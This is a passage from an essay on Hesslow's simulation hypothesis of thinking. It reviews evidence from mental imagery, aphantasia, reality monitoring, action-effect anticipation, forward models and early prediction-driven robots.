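In 2012 Hesslow wrote that imagining something visual strongly activates primary visual cortex. Later work makes this doubtful. In *Visual mental imagery in typical imagers and in aphantasia* (2023), Liu, Zhan and colleagues used an unusually powerful scanner to study ten people with ordinary imagery and ten who reported none. The participants heard two words, such as "beaver" and "fox", and formed an image of each. Eight seconds later they heard a word such as "long" and chose the animal it described better. Other trials involved colours, faces, written words and the map of France.

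In people with ordinary imagery, imagining and seeing activated some of the same patches of the higher visual areas. The early areas, including primary visual cortex, showed no such overlap, and the part of primary visual cortex that handles the centre of gaze became less active than usual during imagery. Other groups have identified what people are imagining from activity in early areas, so those areas may well take part at times. But Liu and colleagues cite patients who can still form mental images after damage to the early areas, which means imagery does not require them.

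The timing of the activity supports the same conclusion. In *Differential temporal dynamics during visual imagery and perception* (2018), Dijkstra, Mostert and colleagues measured the brain's magnetic fields. Activity during imagery resembled the activity about 160 milliseconds after a person sees something and from 300 milliseconds on, but not the activity at the very start of seeing.

Some patients have the opposite problem and lose their imagery while their sight remains good. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a published lecture, describes a man known as MX who suddenly could no longer picture his wife's face or familiar places. The lecture reports that he still scored in the normal range on tests of language and memory, including visual memory.

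Hesslow can reconcile such cases with his hypothesis if seeing and imagining share only the higher brain areas. Signals from the eyes reach those areas through the early visual cortex, while the signals that start an image come from elsewhere in the brain, so damage to one route may leave the other working. Damage to the higher areas should affect both abilities, and Fleming and Dijkstra note that it can. The explanation is reasonable, but it narrows his claim. Imagining a flight of steps is then like only the later stages of seeing one, and a patient who keeps one ability and loses the other counts against the hypothesis only if the damage is in the shared areas.

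Pain fits his assumption less well than sight does. For *Precision Functional Mapping of Imagined and Experienced Pain*, Sun, Petre and colleagues (2025) scanned nine people for more than seven hours each while they felt or imagined pain in eight parts of the body. Imagining pain activated some of the regions that respond to real pain, but did not reliably reproduce the patterns that distinguish pain in one part of the body from pain in another. Brain activity during imagined and real pain was more similar in areas that are not specific to any one sense. If simulated pain lacks a location, imagining pain resembles feeling it less than imagining a saxophone resembles seeing one.

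### Telling imagined things from real ones

If imagined steps prompt the same responses as real ones, the traveller needs a way to know that she shouldn't lift her foot. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that this need arises because people use imagination to guide what they do.

People sometimes confuse imagination and perception. In an early experiment by Cheves Perky, discussed in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, participants described objects while dim pictures of them appeared, and mistook the pictures for their own imagination. People also make the opposite mistake and take something imagined to be real. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested each participant only once, because people soon learn to expect real images. They concluded that the brain mixes imagined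 and perceived signals and judges whether something is real by how strong the result is.

Dijkstra later led a scanning experiment in which people looked for a faint pattern while imagining one. According to Scientific American, people who imagined the pattern they were looking for were more likely to report seeing it, even when it wasn't there. The team's paper, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, links these judgements to the combined strength of imagined and real signals in the fusiform gyrus, part of the higher visual areas. Nakamura and Lau (2025) describe higher brain regions as monitoring those signals in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*.

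These confusions support Hesslow's claim of resemblance, since people would be unlikely to mistake a stored description for a faint pattern. They also raise the question, which he leaves open, of whether a weak perception prompts only a weak action. If so, the weakness of the signal would explain both why the traveller's foot stays still and how she knows the steps aren't there. But participants in these experiments reported what they saw, so the results don't show whether the motor system uses signal strength in this way.

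### People who report no images

About 1 to 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, which means they report little or no voluntary imagery. Researchers usually identify them with a questionnaire that asks how vividly they can picture scenes such as a rising sun. Phillips, who considers himself aphantasic, reviews how people with aphantasia perform on tasks that seem to require imagery.

Zoë Pounder and colleagues (2022) gave people with aphantasia a mental rotation task and a planning puzzle. In the puzzle, they had to work out the fewest moves needed to rearrange three coloured balls without touching anything. This seems ideal for a simulation chain, because the player has to imagine the result of one move before choosing the next. People with aphantasia were as accurate as others on both tasks, though a little slower on the harder puzzles. Their rotation times increased with the angle in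 the usual way.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the ten people with aphantasia were slower than the others by 0.21 seconds when they had to imagine the pictures and by 0.43 seconds when the pictures were in front of them. They were as accurate as the others in both cases. Since they were slower even when they could see the pictures, their slowness when imagining them isn't good evidence that they were doing without images.

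People with aphantasia differ from others in involuntary responses. Phillips describes experiments in which most people's pupils responded to imagined brightness and their skin sweated as they read frightening stories. People with aphantasia showed neither response, though they did sweat at frightening pictures. In a third experiment, each eye saw a different pattern, so that only one pattern was visible at a time. Imagining one pattern beforehand made most people more likely to see it first, but had no effect on people with aphantasia. Monzel, Keidel and Reuter (2021), in *Imagine, and you will find*, similarly found that imagining a target helped people with aphantasia less when they searched for it. These results make it hard to dismiss aphantasia as an unusual way of describing ordinary imagery. They also suggest that whatever happens in these people's brains does not act as a visual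 stimulus in the usual way.

#### Simulation without awareness

Hesslow could say that people with aphantasia simulate perceptions but aren't aware of them. Liu and colleagues found that when people with aphantasia tried to form images, their higher visual areas became active in much the same places as other people's. UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) reports a study by Chang and colleagues in which their primary visual cortex was also active, although they saw nothing. Also, aphantasia concerns voluntary imagery, whereas simulation chains need not be voluntary. Many people with aphantasia report visual dreams. But evidence that they have involuntary images while awake is mixed, according to *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*.

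The brain activity of people with aphantasia when they try to imagine something may not resemble perception. Chang and colleagues trained a program on this activity, and it could tell what people were trying to imagine. But Phillips notes that the patterns did not carry over to what they saw, as they did in other people. For this reason, Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) argue in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* that the activity should not count as unconscious imagery. They apply the same argument to Liu's own experiments. In Liu's scanning study, activity in a part of the left fusiform gyrus was less similar between imagining and seeing in people with aphantasia than in other people. That region was also less closely coordinated with the frontal and parietal areas. This is awkward for Hesslow's hypothesis, because a simulated perception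 has to reach the frontal lobes to prompt the next action.

He might drop the requirement that simulated perception resemble real perception, and one of the robots built to test his hypothesis steered by simulated input that looked nothing like its real input. But "simulated perception" would then mean any internal state that prompts a useful next action, which is close to the representations he wanted to do without. A simulation that nobody experiences would also be a problem for a theory of consciousness, even if it explained how people solve puzzles.

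#### Simulation in another sense or in words

A person who can't picture a shape might still imagine turning it by hand. This reply requires very little change to Hesslow's hypothesis, which always included touch and movement, and people who have been blind from birth can do mental rotation. Phillips proposes something similar. He distinguishes imagery of how things look, including their colour and brightness, from spatial imagery of where they are and how they are arranged. He argues that most people diagnosed with aphantasia lack only the first kind. The usual questionnaire doesn't cover spatial imagery, and on one that does, people with aphantasia report as much of it as anyone else.

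Brain damage can separate visual imagery from spatial imagery. One patient had excellent spatial imagery but could not properly imagine colours, faces or animals, and another had good visual imagery but very poor spatial imagery. The distinction also explains why people with aphantasia can rotate shapes even though their pupils do not respond to imagined light. It fits the planning puzzle too, because a player can keep track of where each ball has gone without picturing it.

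How much of a problem this is for the simulation hypothesis depends on what spatial imagery is. If it consists of imagined reaching and touching, it is simulated perception in Hesslow's sense. But Phillips allows that some of it may be amodal, belonging to no particular sense. A simulated perception is supposed to resemble perceiving something, and it isn't clear what activity in sensory cortex an amodal layout would resemble.

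People can use words instead of images in some tasks, and Hesslow counts silent speech as simulation too. Eight of the ten people with aphantasia in a study by Liu and colleagues said they tend to divide a picture into parts and label them. However, Phillips describes an experiment designed to prevent such labeling, in which people saw a striped patch for a quarter of a second and had to remember its angle for nine seconds. Those with the lowest possible imagery scores did as well as everyone else.

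This reply seems not to apply to the roughly 24 per cent of people with aphantasia in one large survey who reported no imagery in any sense. But *No clear evidence of a difference between individuals who self-report an absence*, a study of auditory imagery, found that people who say they have no auditory imagery perform much like others on tasks that are supposed to need it. So people who report no imagery at all may still have spatial or auditory abilities that they don't recognise as imagery.

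#### Thinking without simulation

Hesslow could instead accept that some people solve these problems by other means. MX seems to have done so. The lecture on working memory reports that he was as accurate as other people at mental rotation, but that his response times hardly changed between rotations of 40 and 160 degrees. He said he compared the angles between parts of the objects. On a task with rotated letters, his response times followed the normal pattern and his brain showed an electrical signal typical of mental rotation, so he apparently still had some ability to rotate things in imagination.

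This reply is consistent with Hesslow's more cautious claim that simulation accounts for some very important kinds of thinking. But if MX can reach the right answer by comparing angles, people with vivid images might be doing something similar, and their images might accompany their thinking without contributing to it. The difference in timing is some evidence that they use another method, since people who compared angles as MX did should not take longer as the angle grows. That method could still be spatial rather than visual.

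People who lack both visual and spatial imagery would provide a better test, but they appear to be rare. Phillips cites a survey of 434 people in which about 3 per cent reported no visual imagery, a slightly larger share reported no spatial imagery, and only one person reported lacking both. If such people could solve the ball puzzle as well as anyone else, and without talking themselves through it, Hesslow would have to accept that at least one kind of planning doesn't need simulated perception.

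## Anticipation: how one simulated step leads to the next

Covert actions and simulated perceptions form a train of thought only if one leads to the other. When the traveller imagines turning left, some mechanism has to produce the view from the far corner, and that view should roughly match what she would really see. Hesslow's third assumption is that she learned to link the turn with the view simply by moving about and seeing what followed.

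### The loop

Hesslow uses capital letters for events outside the brain and small letters for activity inside it. The traveller stands at the station entrance (S₁). The sight of it produces activity in her sensory cortex (s₁), which leads her to prepare a step forward (r₁), and she takes the step (R₁). This brings her into the square (S₂), which produces new sensory activity (s₂) and leads her to prepare the next step (r₂). After many such walks, her brain has learned to associate r₁ with s₂, which regularly follows it. Preparing the step in the presence of s₁ then produces activity like s₂ before her leg moves, even if it never does. This simulated s₂ can prompt r₂, which produces a simulated s₃, and so on.

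Hesslow doesn't write this as mathematics, but two equations make the structure clearer:

r(t) = policy(s(t))

s(t+1) = predict(s(t), r(t))

Here s(t) is the sensory activity at step t, and r(t) is the response it prepares. The policy stands for everything the traveller has learned about responding to what she perceives. On a real walk, the next s comes from the world, whereas in a simulation the second equation generates it, much as a learned world model does in some AI systems.

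The prediction needs both inputs because the result of an action depends on where a person is. Turning left at the station brings a different view from turning left at the friend's front door. Hesslow's slides describe only a link between r₁ and s₂, but his review adds that s₁ must be present. The hypothesis would fail without this addition.

The second equation also assumes that s(t) contains everything relevant. Suppose the traveller turns her back on a parked van and faces a blank wall. The wall looks the same whether or not the van is there, but what she would see on turning round again does not. Her brain must therefore keep some trace of the van. Hesslow's account of the monkey and its hidden food suggests that it could do this by continuing to prepare her to look at the van or walk round it.

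Many theories of movement hold that the brain sends a copy of each motor command, an efference copy, to areas that predict its results. Hesslow goes further, saying that every stage of preparation can call up a perception, including the general commands at the very front of the brain. Without this, nobody could imagine going to Paris in a single simulated step. He also allows one perception to call up another directly. For example, after people have repeatedly seen a word together with a sound, the word alone activates their auditory cortex. So a simulation chain doesn't need an action at every link, although Hesslow is most interested in actions.

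### The rat that avoided the dark box

Hesslow's main example is an experiment that Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman published in 1949. Rats explored a T-shaped maze with a dark box at the end of the left arm and a light box at the end of the right arm. Both boxes contained food, so the rats had equal reason to turn either way. The experimenters then gave the rats electric shocks in a separate dark chamber similar to the left-hand box. Back in the maze, the rats immediately turned right, although nobody had ever punished them for turning left.

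According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, animals repeat actions that have brought them rewards. Both turns had brought food, so the law does not explain why the rats would prefer one. Tolman proposed that rats form a cognitive map of their surroundings. A rat with such a map could work out that the left arm leads to a place like the one where it received the shocks.

Hesslow explains the result without a map:

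1. At the junction, the rat begins to prepare a left turn.
2. The preparation calls up the sight of the dark box, because the rat learned during its exploration that the one leads to the other.
3. The shocks have made this sight frightening, so the rat becomes anxious.
4. The anxiety suppresses the turn before the rat completes it.

A right turn calls up the light box, which causes no anxiety, so the rat goes that way.

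This account is appealing because it needs only learned associations and conditioned fear. But after turning left, a rat sees the left arm before it sees the box. The rat must therefore run through a short chain of simulated steps, or prepare something as general as "go to the left-hand box". The sight of the left arm alone might also remind the rat of the dark box, as the word reminded people of the sound. The rat could then avoid the arm without preparing to enter it, and the experiment would provide no evidence about covert action.

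Hesslow explained reward devaluation in the same way in 2002. In these experiments, rats learn to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenters then repeatedly pair one food with lithium chloride, which makes the rats ill. When the rats get the lever and chain back, they avoid the response that used to produce that food, although the response itself has never made them ill. Some psychologists conclude that rats have beliefs about causes and can represent goals. Hesslow thinks that preparing the response evokes a simulated perception of the food, which now repels them. Again, the sight of the lever alone might evoke that perception. To rule this out, an experiment would need to use the same object for both responses, such as a lever that rats push left for one food and right for the other.

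The two theories make different predictions about what else an animal knows. Someone with a map of the route from A to B can also work out the way back, but a learned link runs in only one direction. Hesslow cites evidence that people can sometimes follow a route one way and not the other. He also describes student nurses who, after two years of working in a complicated hospital building, found their way around effectively but had not formed anything like a floor plan. He concedes that people may use maps in some circumstances. Short cuts would be a better test, because an animal with a map could tell the direction of a place across ground it has never crossed, but an animal with only a chain of learned links would have no link to follow there.

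### New routes from old links

The hypothesis allows people to simulate sequences of actions they have never carried out, without which it would explain very little thinking. Suppose that the traveller has often walked from the station to the square, and on other visits has taken a bus to the square and walked from there to the market. She has never walked from the station to the market, but the imagined first walk ends with a view of the square, which can prompt the second walk. If movement m₁ leads from a to b, and m₂ leads from b to c, then a person can simulate m₁ followed by m₂ and predict c. If each of ten places has links to three others, those thirty links produce 243 different sequences of five steps from any starting place.

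Hesslow reports that Ron Chrisley showed something similar in 1990 with a robot whose neural network learned to predict what the robot would sense after a given movement. The network could derive the equivalent of a map from these predictions. Hesslow concludes that "map" may just be a convenient name for a set of predictive associations.

Hesslow also says that he can imagine flying an aeroplane. He has never flown one, but he has sat in front of instrument panels, pulled levers and looked out of aeroplane windows. These experiences don't share a view that connects them, as the two walks do, so the links must also extend to situations that merely resemble the original ones. Esser, Haider and colleagues (2023) report some evidence for this in *Action–effect knowledge transfers to similar effect stimuli*. They taught people which responses produced which effects and then presented new effects.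 People tended to choose the response that had produced something similar. But their choices went from an effect to an action, the reverse of Hesslow's link, and the new effects resembled the old ones much more closely than a lever in the air resembles one on the ground. Someone who has only pulled levers on the ground may imagine a flight vividly and be quite wrong about how the aeroplane would respond.

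### Choosing, judging and stopping

The two equations describe a single path, in which the policy gives one response and the prediction gives one result. They include no way to compare that result with what another response would have produced, which is a serious gap in an account of problem-solving.

On Hesslow's account, a player planning her moves in the Tower of London, a puzzle with coloured balls, simulates moving a ball and imagines seeing the new arrangement. This prompts the next simulated move, and so on until she reaches a good or bad result. Brain scans of people doing the puzzle show activity in premotor and sensory areas, as he would expect. The basal ganglia are also active, and people with Parkinson's disease, which reduces the basal ganglia's supply of dopamine, perform differently from others on the puzzle.

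However, a player whose third imagined move doesn't help has to go back to the second and try something else. The chain doesn't store earlier arrangements, and even if she got back to one, a fixed policy would produce the same response as before. Recombination is useful because it allows so many sequences, but their number also makes the puzzle hard. With three options at each of five moves, she can't try all 243 sequences, so she needs a way to drop the poor ones early.

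In 2002, Hesslow proposed that learned emotional responses evaluate simulated actions. A simulated perception evokes the emotion that the person has come to associate with it, and this rewards or punishes the simulated action that led there. The effect may then carry over to the real action. He also suggested that the cerebellum, having learned that a certain sight signals trouble, might help to suppress the response being prepared. The stimuli that trigger ordinary behaviour also trigger simulations, so in everyday life our thoughts are always a few steps ahead of events. No inner agent starts the simulations or inspects their results. Hesslow added that how simulations are evaluated was an important question but outside the scope of his article.

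The idea that emotion evaluates simulated steps is convincing for the rat. It is less convincing for the puzzle, because a badly placed ball doesn't cause fear, and the right move sometimes takes a ball further from its final position. A player guided by a pleasant feeling of progress would reject that move. Satisfaction at matching the target could end the chain of simulated moves, which partly answers the complaint that Hesslow has no stopping rule, but it doesn't help the player reach the target.

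The puzzle stays in front of the player, so after a dead end she can look at the real balls and start again. If the bad result has weakened her first response, she may respond differently this time. But looking at the balls can't return her to the middle of an imagined sequence. For that she needs working memory. Hesslow explains working memory as a sustained covert action, but he doesn't show how associations alone could let her store a position, abandon a line of moves and return to that position.

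### How errors build up

Each simulated perception is the starting point for the next, so mistakes accumulate. If each step has an independent probability of 0.95 of being good enough to use, a chain of *n* steps has a probability of 0.95ⁿ of succeeding, which is about 0.77 for five steps and 0.36 for twenty. For a twenty-step chain to succeed nine times out of ten, each step would have to be good enough about 99.5 per cent of the time.

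Real errors aren't independent. If the traveller imagines the wrong street, everything she imagines afterwards will probably be wrong too. But a familiar landmark may put her back on course, because even a vague simulated view of the cathedral can call up what she has learned about it.

There is some evidence that error accumulates over much shorter periods. *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* (Grush, 2002) describes an experiment in which people moved a hand and then judged how far it had gone. They overestimated the distance, and the error grew with the duration of the movement up to about one second, then fell. The experimenters attributed the fall to sensations arriving from the arm. A person who only imagines a movement has no such sensations to correct the error.

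General commands reduce the problem by shortening the chain. A traveller who imagines going to the square, then to the stairs, then to the flat simulates three steps instead of several hundred. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, she succeeds about 86 per cent of the time, but she may overlook something on the way, such as a locked gate.

### Evidence that actions call up perceptions

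In 2002 Hesslow called anticipation highly plausible but less well supported than his other two assumptions. Ten years later he still wrote that there was "not much direct evidence" for it. He relied mainly on experiments in which moving, or imagining moving, changes what people imagine seeing.

*Motor Processes in Mental Rotation* (Wexler, Kosslyn and Berthoz, 1997) describes the most detailed of these studies. Twelve people studied a shape for five seconds. An arrow then showed the angle at which it would reappear, and they had 1.5 seconds to imagine the turn before judging whether the new shape was the same or a mirror image. Meanwhile they turned a joystick, which they couldn't see, at a speed they had practised. In the first session, they averaged 1.68 seconds to answer when the hand and the imagined shape turned the same way, and 2.13 seconds when they turned in opposite directions.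 The speed of the hand also mattered. People who turned the joystick slowly in the first session and fast in the second became much quicker at mental rotation, while those who did the reverse became slightly slower despite the practice.

The link between speeds is hard to explain as confusion between "clockwise" and "anticlockwise". But in the second session the effect of direction almost disappeared, with averages of 1.60 and 1.65 seconds. Wexler and colleagues suggest that turning the joystick had become automatic, or that people had found other ways to compare the shapes, as some of them reported. In *Motor Processes in Children's Mental Rotation*, Frick (2009) found an effect of direction in children aged five and eight but not in eleven-year-olds or adults. So movement can drive an imagined view, but adults often seem able to imagine the rotation without it.

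Wohlschläger's experiments traced the interference to planning a hand movement rather than preparing or executing it. This supports Hesslow's claim that early, general commands can call up perceptions, but not his claim that all the later stages of preparation can too.

Hesslow also cites Daniel Schwartz and John Black, who asked people about tilting glasses of water. In one version of the problem, a wide glass and a narrow glass are filled to the same level, and people are asked which will spill first as they tilt. They often get this wrong, but when they close their eyes and imagine tilting each glass until the water reaches the rim, they often realise that the wide one spills first. Imagining the action therefore gives them information they could not state beforehand. Zenon Pylyshyn could call this tacit knowledge, but it would be knowledge people can reach by imagining an action and not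 by thinking about the question in words.

Eye movements provide another kind of evidence. When people recall a scene while facing a blank screen, they tend to look where the objects were. According to *The function of "looking-at-nothing" for sequential sensorimotor tasks*, recall gets worse when experimenters make people look elsewhere, so the eye movements seem to help. But *A consensus-based elastic matching algorithm for mapping recall fixations onto encoding fixations* reports that people return to the right places without necessarily repeating the original order, so they are not simply replaying a chain of glances. Each glance may instead call up what belongs at that place, which is closer to Hesslow's idea of links that people can recombine.

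*Individual face- and house-related eye movement patterns distinctively activate FFA and PPA* (2019) tested whether eye movements alone affect the visual areas. People followed a dot across a plain background as it traced the path that someone's eyes had taken over a picture of a face or a house. Areas that respond to faces and places responded to these eye movements even though no picture was on the screen. The researchers could use activity in these areas to tell the two kinds of path apart, and they could do so better when the path came from the person's own eyes.

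#### Teaching people a new link

Researchers can also teach people to link an action with its sensory effect, then look for that link in the brain. In *The internal anticipation of sensory action effects* (Kühn, Seurinck and colleagues, 2010), one button brought up pictures of faces and another brought up houses. People then pressed whichever button they liked, with no pictures shown. Pressing the "face" button now raised activity in the brain area that responds to faces, and pressing the "house" button did so in the area that responds to places. *The auditory brain in action* describes a similar experiment with tones, in which auditory cortex became active after key presses that no longer made any sound.

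This is almost exactly the link from r₁ to s₂, and since the pairings were arbitrary, people must have learned them during the experiment. However, they actually pressed the buttons, and brain scans are too slow to show whether the activity began before the finger moved. Reaction times suggest that it can begin before the movement. *Effect Anticipation Affects Perceptual, Cognitive, and Motor Phases of Response Preparation* cites experiments in which people responded more easily with the left hand when that response made something appear on the left. The effect came after the response, so it could only have helped if people were already anticipating it.

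The best test of a purely covert action comes from Kilteni, Andersson and colleagues (2018), in *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement*. They used the fact that a touch feels weaker when people cause it themselves. A motor pressed on each participant's left index finger for three seconds while the participant rested the right hand, pressed a sensor just above the left finger, or imagined pressing it. Participants then used a slider to reproduce the force they had felt. On average they set it to 2.09 newtons after resting, 1.90 after pressing and 1.91 after imagining. The muscle they would have used to press was no more active during imagining than at rest. When the sensor was 25 centimetres to one side, where pressing it would not resemble touching the other finger, imagining did not make the touch feel weaker.

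Imagining the press thus produced a prediction of a particular sensation in a particular place, even though no one moved. Only twelve people took part in each version, but the result is much more direct evidence than Hesslow had in 2012.

### Why self-caused sensations are weaker

The same result raises a problem for him. Self-caused sensations are weaker than others, which is one reason people can't tickle themselves, and the brain also responds less to a person's own voice. If preparing an action produces activity like the sensation that normally follows, we might expect self-caused sensations to be at least as strong as others. Perhaps the frontal lobes suppress activity in the sensory areas rather than producing it.

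Hesslow replies that the weakened response comes after the movement is complete, so it doesn't rule out a simulated perception before then.

Other experiments partly support him. In *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006) found that a touch felt weaker even when people's fingers unexpectedly failed to meet, so the weakening depends on a prediction rather than a later judgement about who caused the touch. In *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch*, Job, Andersen and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain's magnetic fields while 24 people pressed a lever that triggered a tap on the other hand. Before the tap, a rhythm in the brain's touch area weakened more when the lever was directly above the tapped finger than when it was off to one side. The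 response to the tap was then smaller.

So the brain does prepare the sensory area in advance, as Hesslow's reply requires. But a simulated perception has to resemble the real one, and a weaker rhythm doesn't necessarily resemble feeling a touch. His reply also doesn't fit the experiment by Kilteni and colleagues, in which people never completed a movement and felt the real touch while still imagining.

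He might say that the imagined touch already activates some of the cells that the real touch would have activated, so the real touch adds less activity. Alternatively, the brain may subtract the predicted touch from the incoming signal. The prediction could then be purely inhibitory, and it is hard to see how an inhibitory signal could stand in for a touch and prompt the next action. To decide between these explanations, researchers could have people imagine pressing a finger when no touch arrives, and compare activity in the touch area with activity there during a real touch.

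### A separate predictor?

Most researchers who study self-touch explain it by a forward model, which predicts the next sensory state from the present state and an action. The philosopher Rick Grush calls such a mechanism an emulator and uses it to explain imagery. On his theory, the brain runs an emulator of the body alongside the real body. The emulator receives efference copies of the motor commands, and the brain corrects its predictions by a rule from engineering called a Kalman filter:

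new estimate = prediction + *K* × (sensed value − prediction)

Suppose the emulator predicts that a hand has moved 30 centimetres and the senses indicate 34. If *K* is 0.25, the new estimate is 31 centimetres. The brain sets *K* higher when the senses are more reliable. To imagine a movement, the brain sets *K* to zero, so the senses have no influence, and stops the commands from reaching the muscles.

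Grush agrees with simulation theories that the motor areas are active in imagery, but he thinks a plan to move isn't enough to produce a feeling of moving. He points to people with phantom limbs, who still feel an arm after losing it. Those whose arm was paralysed before the amputation often can't move the phantom. They can plan a movement but don't feel it happen. Grush suggests that during the paralysis the emulator learned that commands to the arm have no effect. He also observes that imagining turning a letter "b" and a letter "d" presumably involves the same hand movement but produces different images.

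These are good objections to a theory that treats imagery as only motor activity, but Hesslow's third assumption supplies the step from plan to sensation that Grush finds missing. Hesslow can say that the paralysed patients learned to associate the command with an unmoving arm, and that the two letters give different results because s₁ differs.

For Grush, an emulator could also be a large associative memory that looks up what happened last time. One of his examples is Murphy, a robot that Bartlett Mel built in the 1980s to reach for objects without hitting obstacles. A camera sent images of Murphy's arm to a grid of 64 by 64 units. Each unit also received the motor commands and signals from its neighbours, so as the arm moved, the grid learned how the image changed with each command. Murphy could then disconnect the camera and the arm, try out movements on the grid, back up when they failed,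 and perform the successful sequence in one go. It used the same grid for perception and prediction. In this respect Murphy is as close to Hesslow's hypothesis as to Grush's, although it could also search and backtrack, which Hesslow's loop cannot do. Grush acknowledges that some executive process must decide when to run an emulator and how to set its starting state.

The disagreement is clearer with theories that, unlike Hesslow's, place the forward model in the cerebellum. Hesslow rejects any separate system for simulation, so he gives the cerebellum the same role in imagined movements as in real ones.

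There is some evidence against Hesslow's view. Job and colleagues found that the cerebellum had more influence on the brain's touch area before people touched themselves than before they made the same movement off to one side. Grush cites a study of people with cerebellar damage who did not experience the size–weight illusion, in which the larger of two equally heavy objects feels lighter. The illusion is thought to depend on an expectation about lifting. But Hesslow can reply that the cerebellum is part of the ordinary motor system. If he includes it in his account, scans showing it active during prediction no longer count against him.

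Selective damage or disruption would be more informative. If the cerebellum makes the predictions, people whose cerebellum is disrupted should still be able to prepare an action and picture a still scene, but not picture how the action would change the scene. If the predictions travel directly from the frontal lobes to sensory cortex, interrupting that route should have the same effect, while the cerebellum continues to weaken the sensation of self-caused touch. Both could be true of different predictions. The cerebellum might predict the feel of a finger press, for example, while the cortex predicts the sight of Paris. The hippocampus may also contribute, since damage to it makes it hard to imagine new experiences, and its replay of past routes could supply some of the links between simulated steps.

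### Are there representations?

Grush says emulators give the brain genuine representations, but Hesslow says his hypothesis does without them. Hesslow's slides give the example of a person who sees a tree and can describe it, point to it, walk towards it or draw it. Imagining a tree can prompt the same behaviour, and he sees no need to add that her brain has made an image of a tree.

Part of this dispute is about how to use the words "representation" and "model". The simulated s₂ stands in for something absent and guides behaviour towards it, and many philosophers would call any such state a representation. Hesslow allows that learned connections could be called a model, and an emulator that works as a lookup table is a model of this kind.

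The emulator is really different from a set of associations if it is what Grush calls an articulated model. Such a model has a separate part for each feature of the thing it models, and these parts affect one another as the real features do. For example, one group of cells might represent the angle of the elbow and another the arm's angular inertia (how strongly it resists being swung). If the arm becomes heavier, the brain can change one part and all its predictions will change accordingly. With a set of associations, the brain would have to learn the new result of each movement separately, except where movements are similar enough for learning about one to carry over to another.

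Researchers could test this by giving people a little experience with a weight on the arm and then asking them to imagine quite different movements. If their imagined movements immediately change in the right way, they probably have something more structured than a list of which events followed which. The traveller with the van behind her raises the same issue. Grush would say that she uses a model of the space around her to keep track of the van, whether or not she can see it. Hesslow would have to explain this with a sustained covert action, which becomes less plausible the more things she can keep track of at once.

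### How much thinking does it explain?

Hesslow's claim that "some very important kinds of thinking" are simulation is easier to defend than the claim that all thinking is simulation, because anticipation lets a person predict what usually follows an action, and not all thinking is about what usually follows.

Mental arithmetic fits the simulation hypothesis. To multiply 47 by 6, a person can say silently that six sevens are forty-two, imagine writing the 2, carry the 4, and continue until she gets 282. Each step is a covert action whose result she learned at school, so the calculation is a simulation chain. The hypothesis explains how she follows the procedure, but not how she understands why it works or how anyone invented it.

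Logical reasoning is harder to explain as simulation. Told that all roses are flowers and that some flowers fade quickly, many people will conclude that some roses fade quickly. This is true of roses, but it doesn't follow, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be poppies. Hesslow's claim that actions call up their "most probable consequences" describes this mistake rather well. To avoid it, a person has to distinguish what is likely from what must be true. She might do so by imagining circles for roses, flowers and things that fade quickly, which would again be a simulation. But she must also understand that one arrangement of the circles that fits the premises and not the conclusion is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow, and the imagined circles don't contain that rule.

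Mathematics has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Someone can imagine adding one to a number and getting a bigger number, and can repeat this as often as she likes. But she can't perceive in this way that there is no largest number, because the claim is about all numbers and she can simulate only finitely many additions. She can silently say "and so on for ever", but Hesslow would still have to explain how she understands these words and why she is entitled to use them.

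Some abstract thoughts seem to come without words or pictures. A person listening to an argument may realise that something is wrong with it before she can say what. Hesslow could reply that she is preparing to object, which is an action and would lead to speech if nothing held it back. But she might have objected on different grounds, and the difference between one objection and another must already exist in her brain before she finds any words. If that difference lies in the general command to object, the command contains most of the thought, and the hypothesis doesn't explain how. Hesslow's more cautious wording allows such thoughts to work in some other way.

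## Robots that steer by their own predictions

Hesslow's loop of covert actions and simulated perceptions is easier to isolate in a robot, which contains only what its builders put into it, than in a brain, which does many things at once. If a robot with little more than this loop can find its way without its sensors, the loop is enough for at least one simple task. This wouldn't show that human brains use the same method, since there are usually several ways to make a robot do the same thing.

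Hesslow tried this with Dan-Anders Jirenhed and Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Skövde in Sweden. They took the idea from an experiment that Lee and Thompson published in 1982. People looked round a room, then closed their eyes and walked to marks on the floor, avoided obstacles and threw things at targets almost as well as with their eyes open. In the robot version, which we call the blindfolded test, the robot first drives with its sensors on. The experimenters then replace the sensor readings with the robot's own predictions, while the wheels keep turning, and see whether it stays on course.

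### Earlier robots that predicted

The basic design is older than Hesslow's hypothesis. *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* (2016), a paper about a later robot, traces it to David Rumelhart and colleagues, who proposed in 1986 that one network could choose actions while another predicted their results. Feeding the second network's predictions back to the first would let the two simulate future events.

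In 1996 Jun Tani used a recurrent network to simulate a robot's future sensor readings and plan a route to a goal. A recurrent network feeds some of its activity back into itself, so it keeps a trace of what came before. Tani and Stefano Nolfi later trained such a network to predict a robot's readings as it moved around two rooms. Patterns of activity in the network came to correspond to corners and corridors, and sequences of these patterns to one room or the other. In 1999 Gross and colleagues built robots that chose their movements by predicting how the sensory input would change. These robots drove faster, had fewer collisions, and began to swerve much sooner than robots that only reacted.

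Hesslow's group started from a robot built by Lisa Meeden and colleagues. It resembled a toy car and alternately approached and avoided a light. It learned better when Meeden's team also trained it to predict its next sensor readings. But neither Meeden's team nor Tani and Nolfi had tested whether a robot could drive on its predictions alone.

### Ten steps without sensors

In *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots*, Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke (2001) ran their experiments in a computer simulation of a Khepera, a round robot about 55 millimetres across with a separate motor for each of its two wheels. The computer simulation was based on measurements from a real Khepera. Eight infrared sensors around the robot's edge detect objects up to about 55 millimetres away. The robot drove through two corridor mazes, one shaped like an h and the other like a T.

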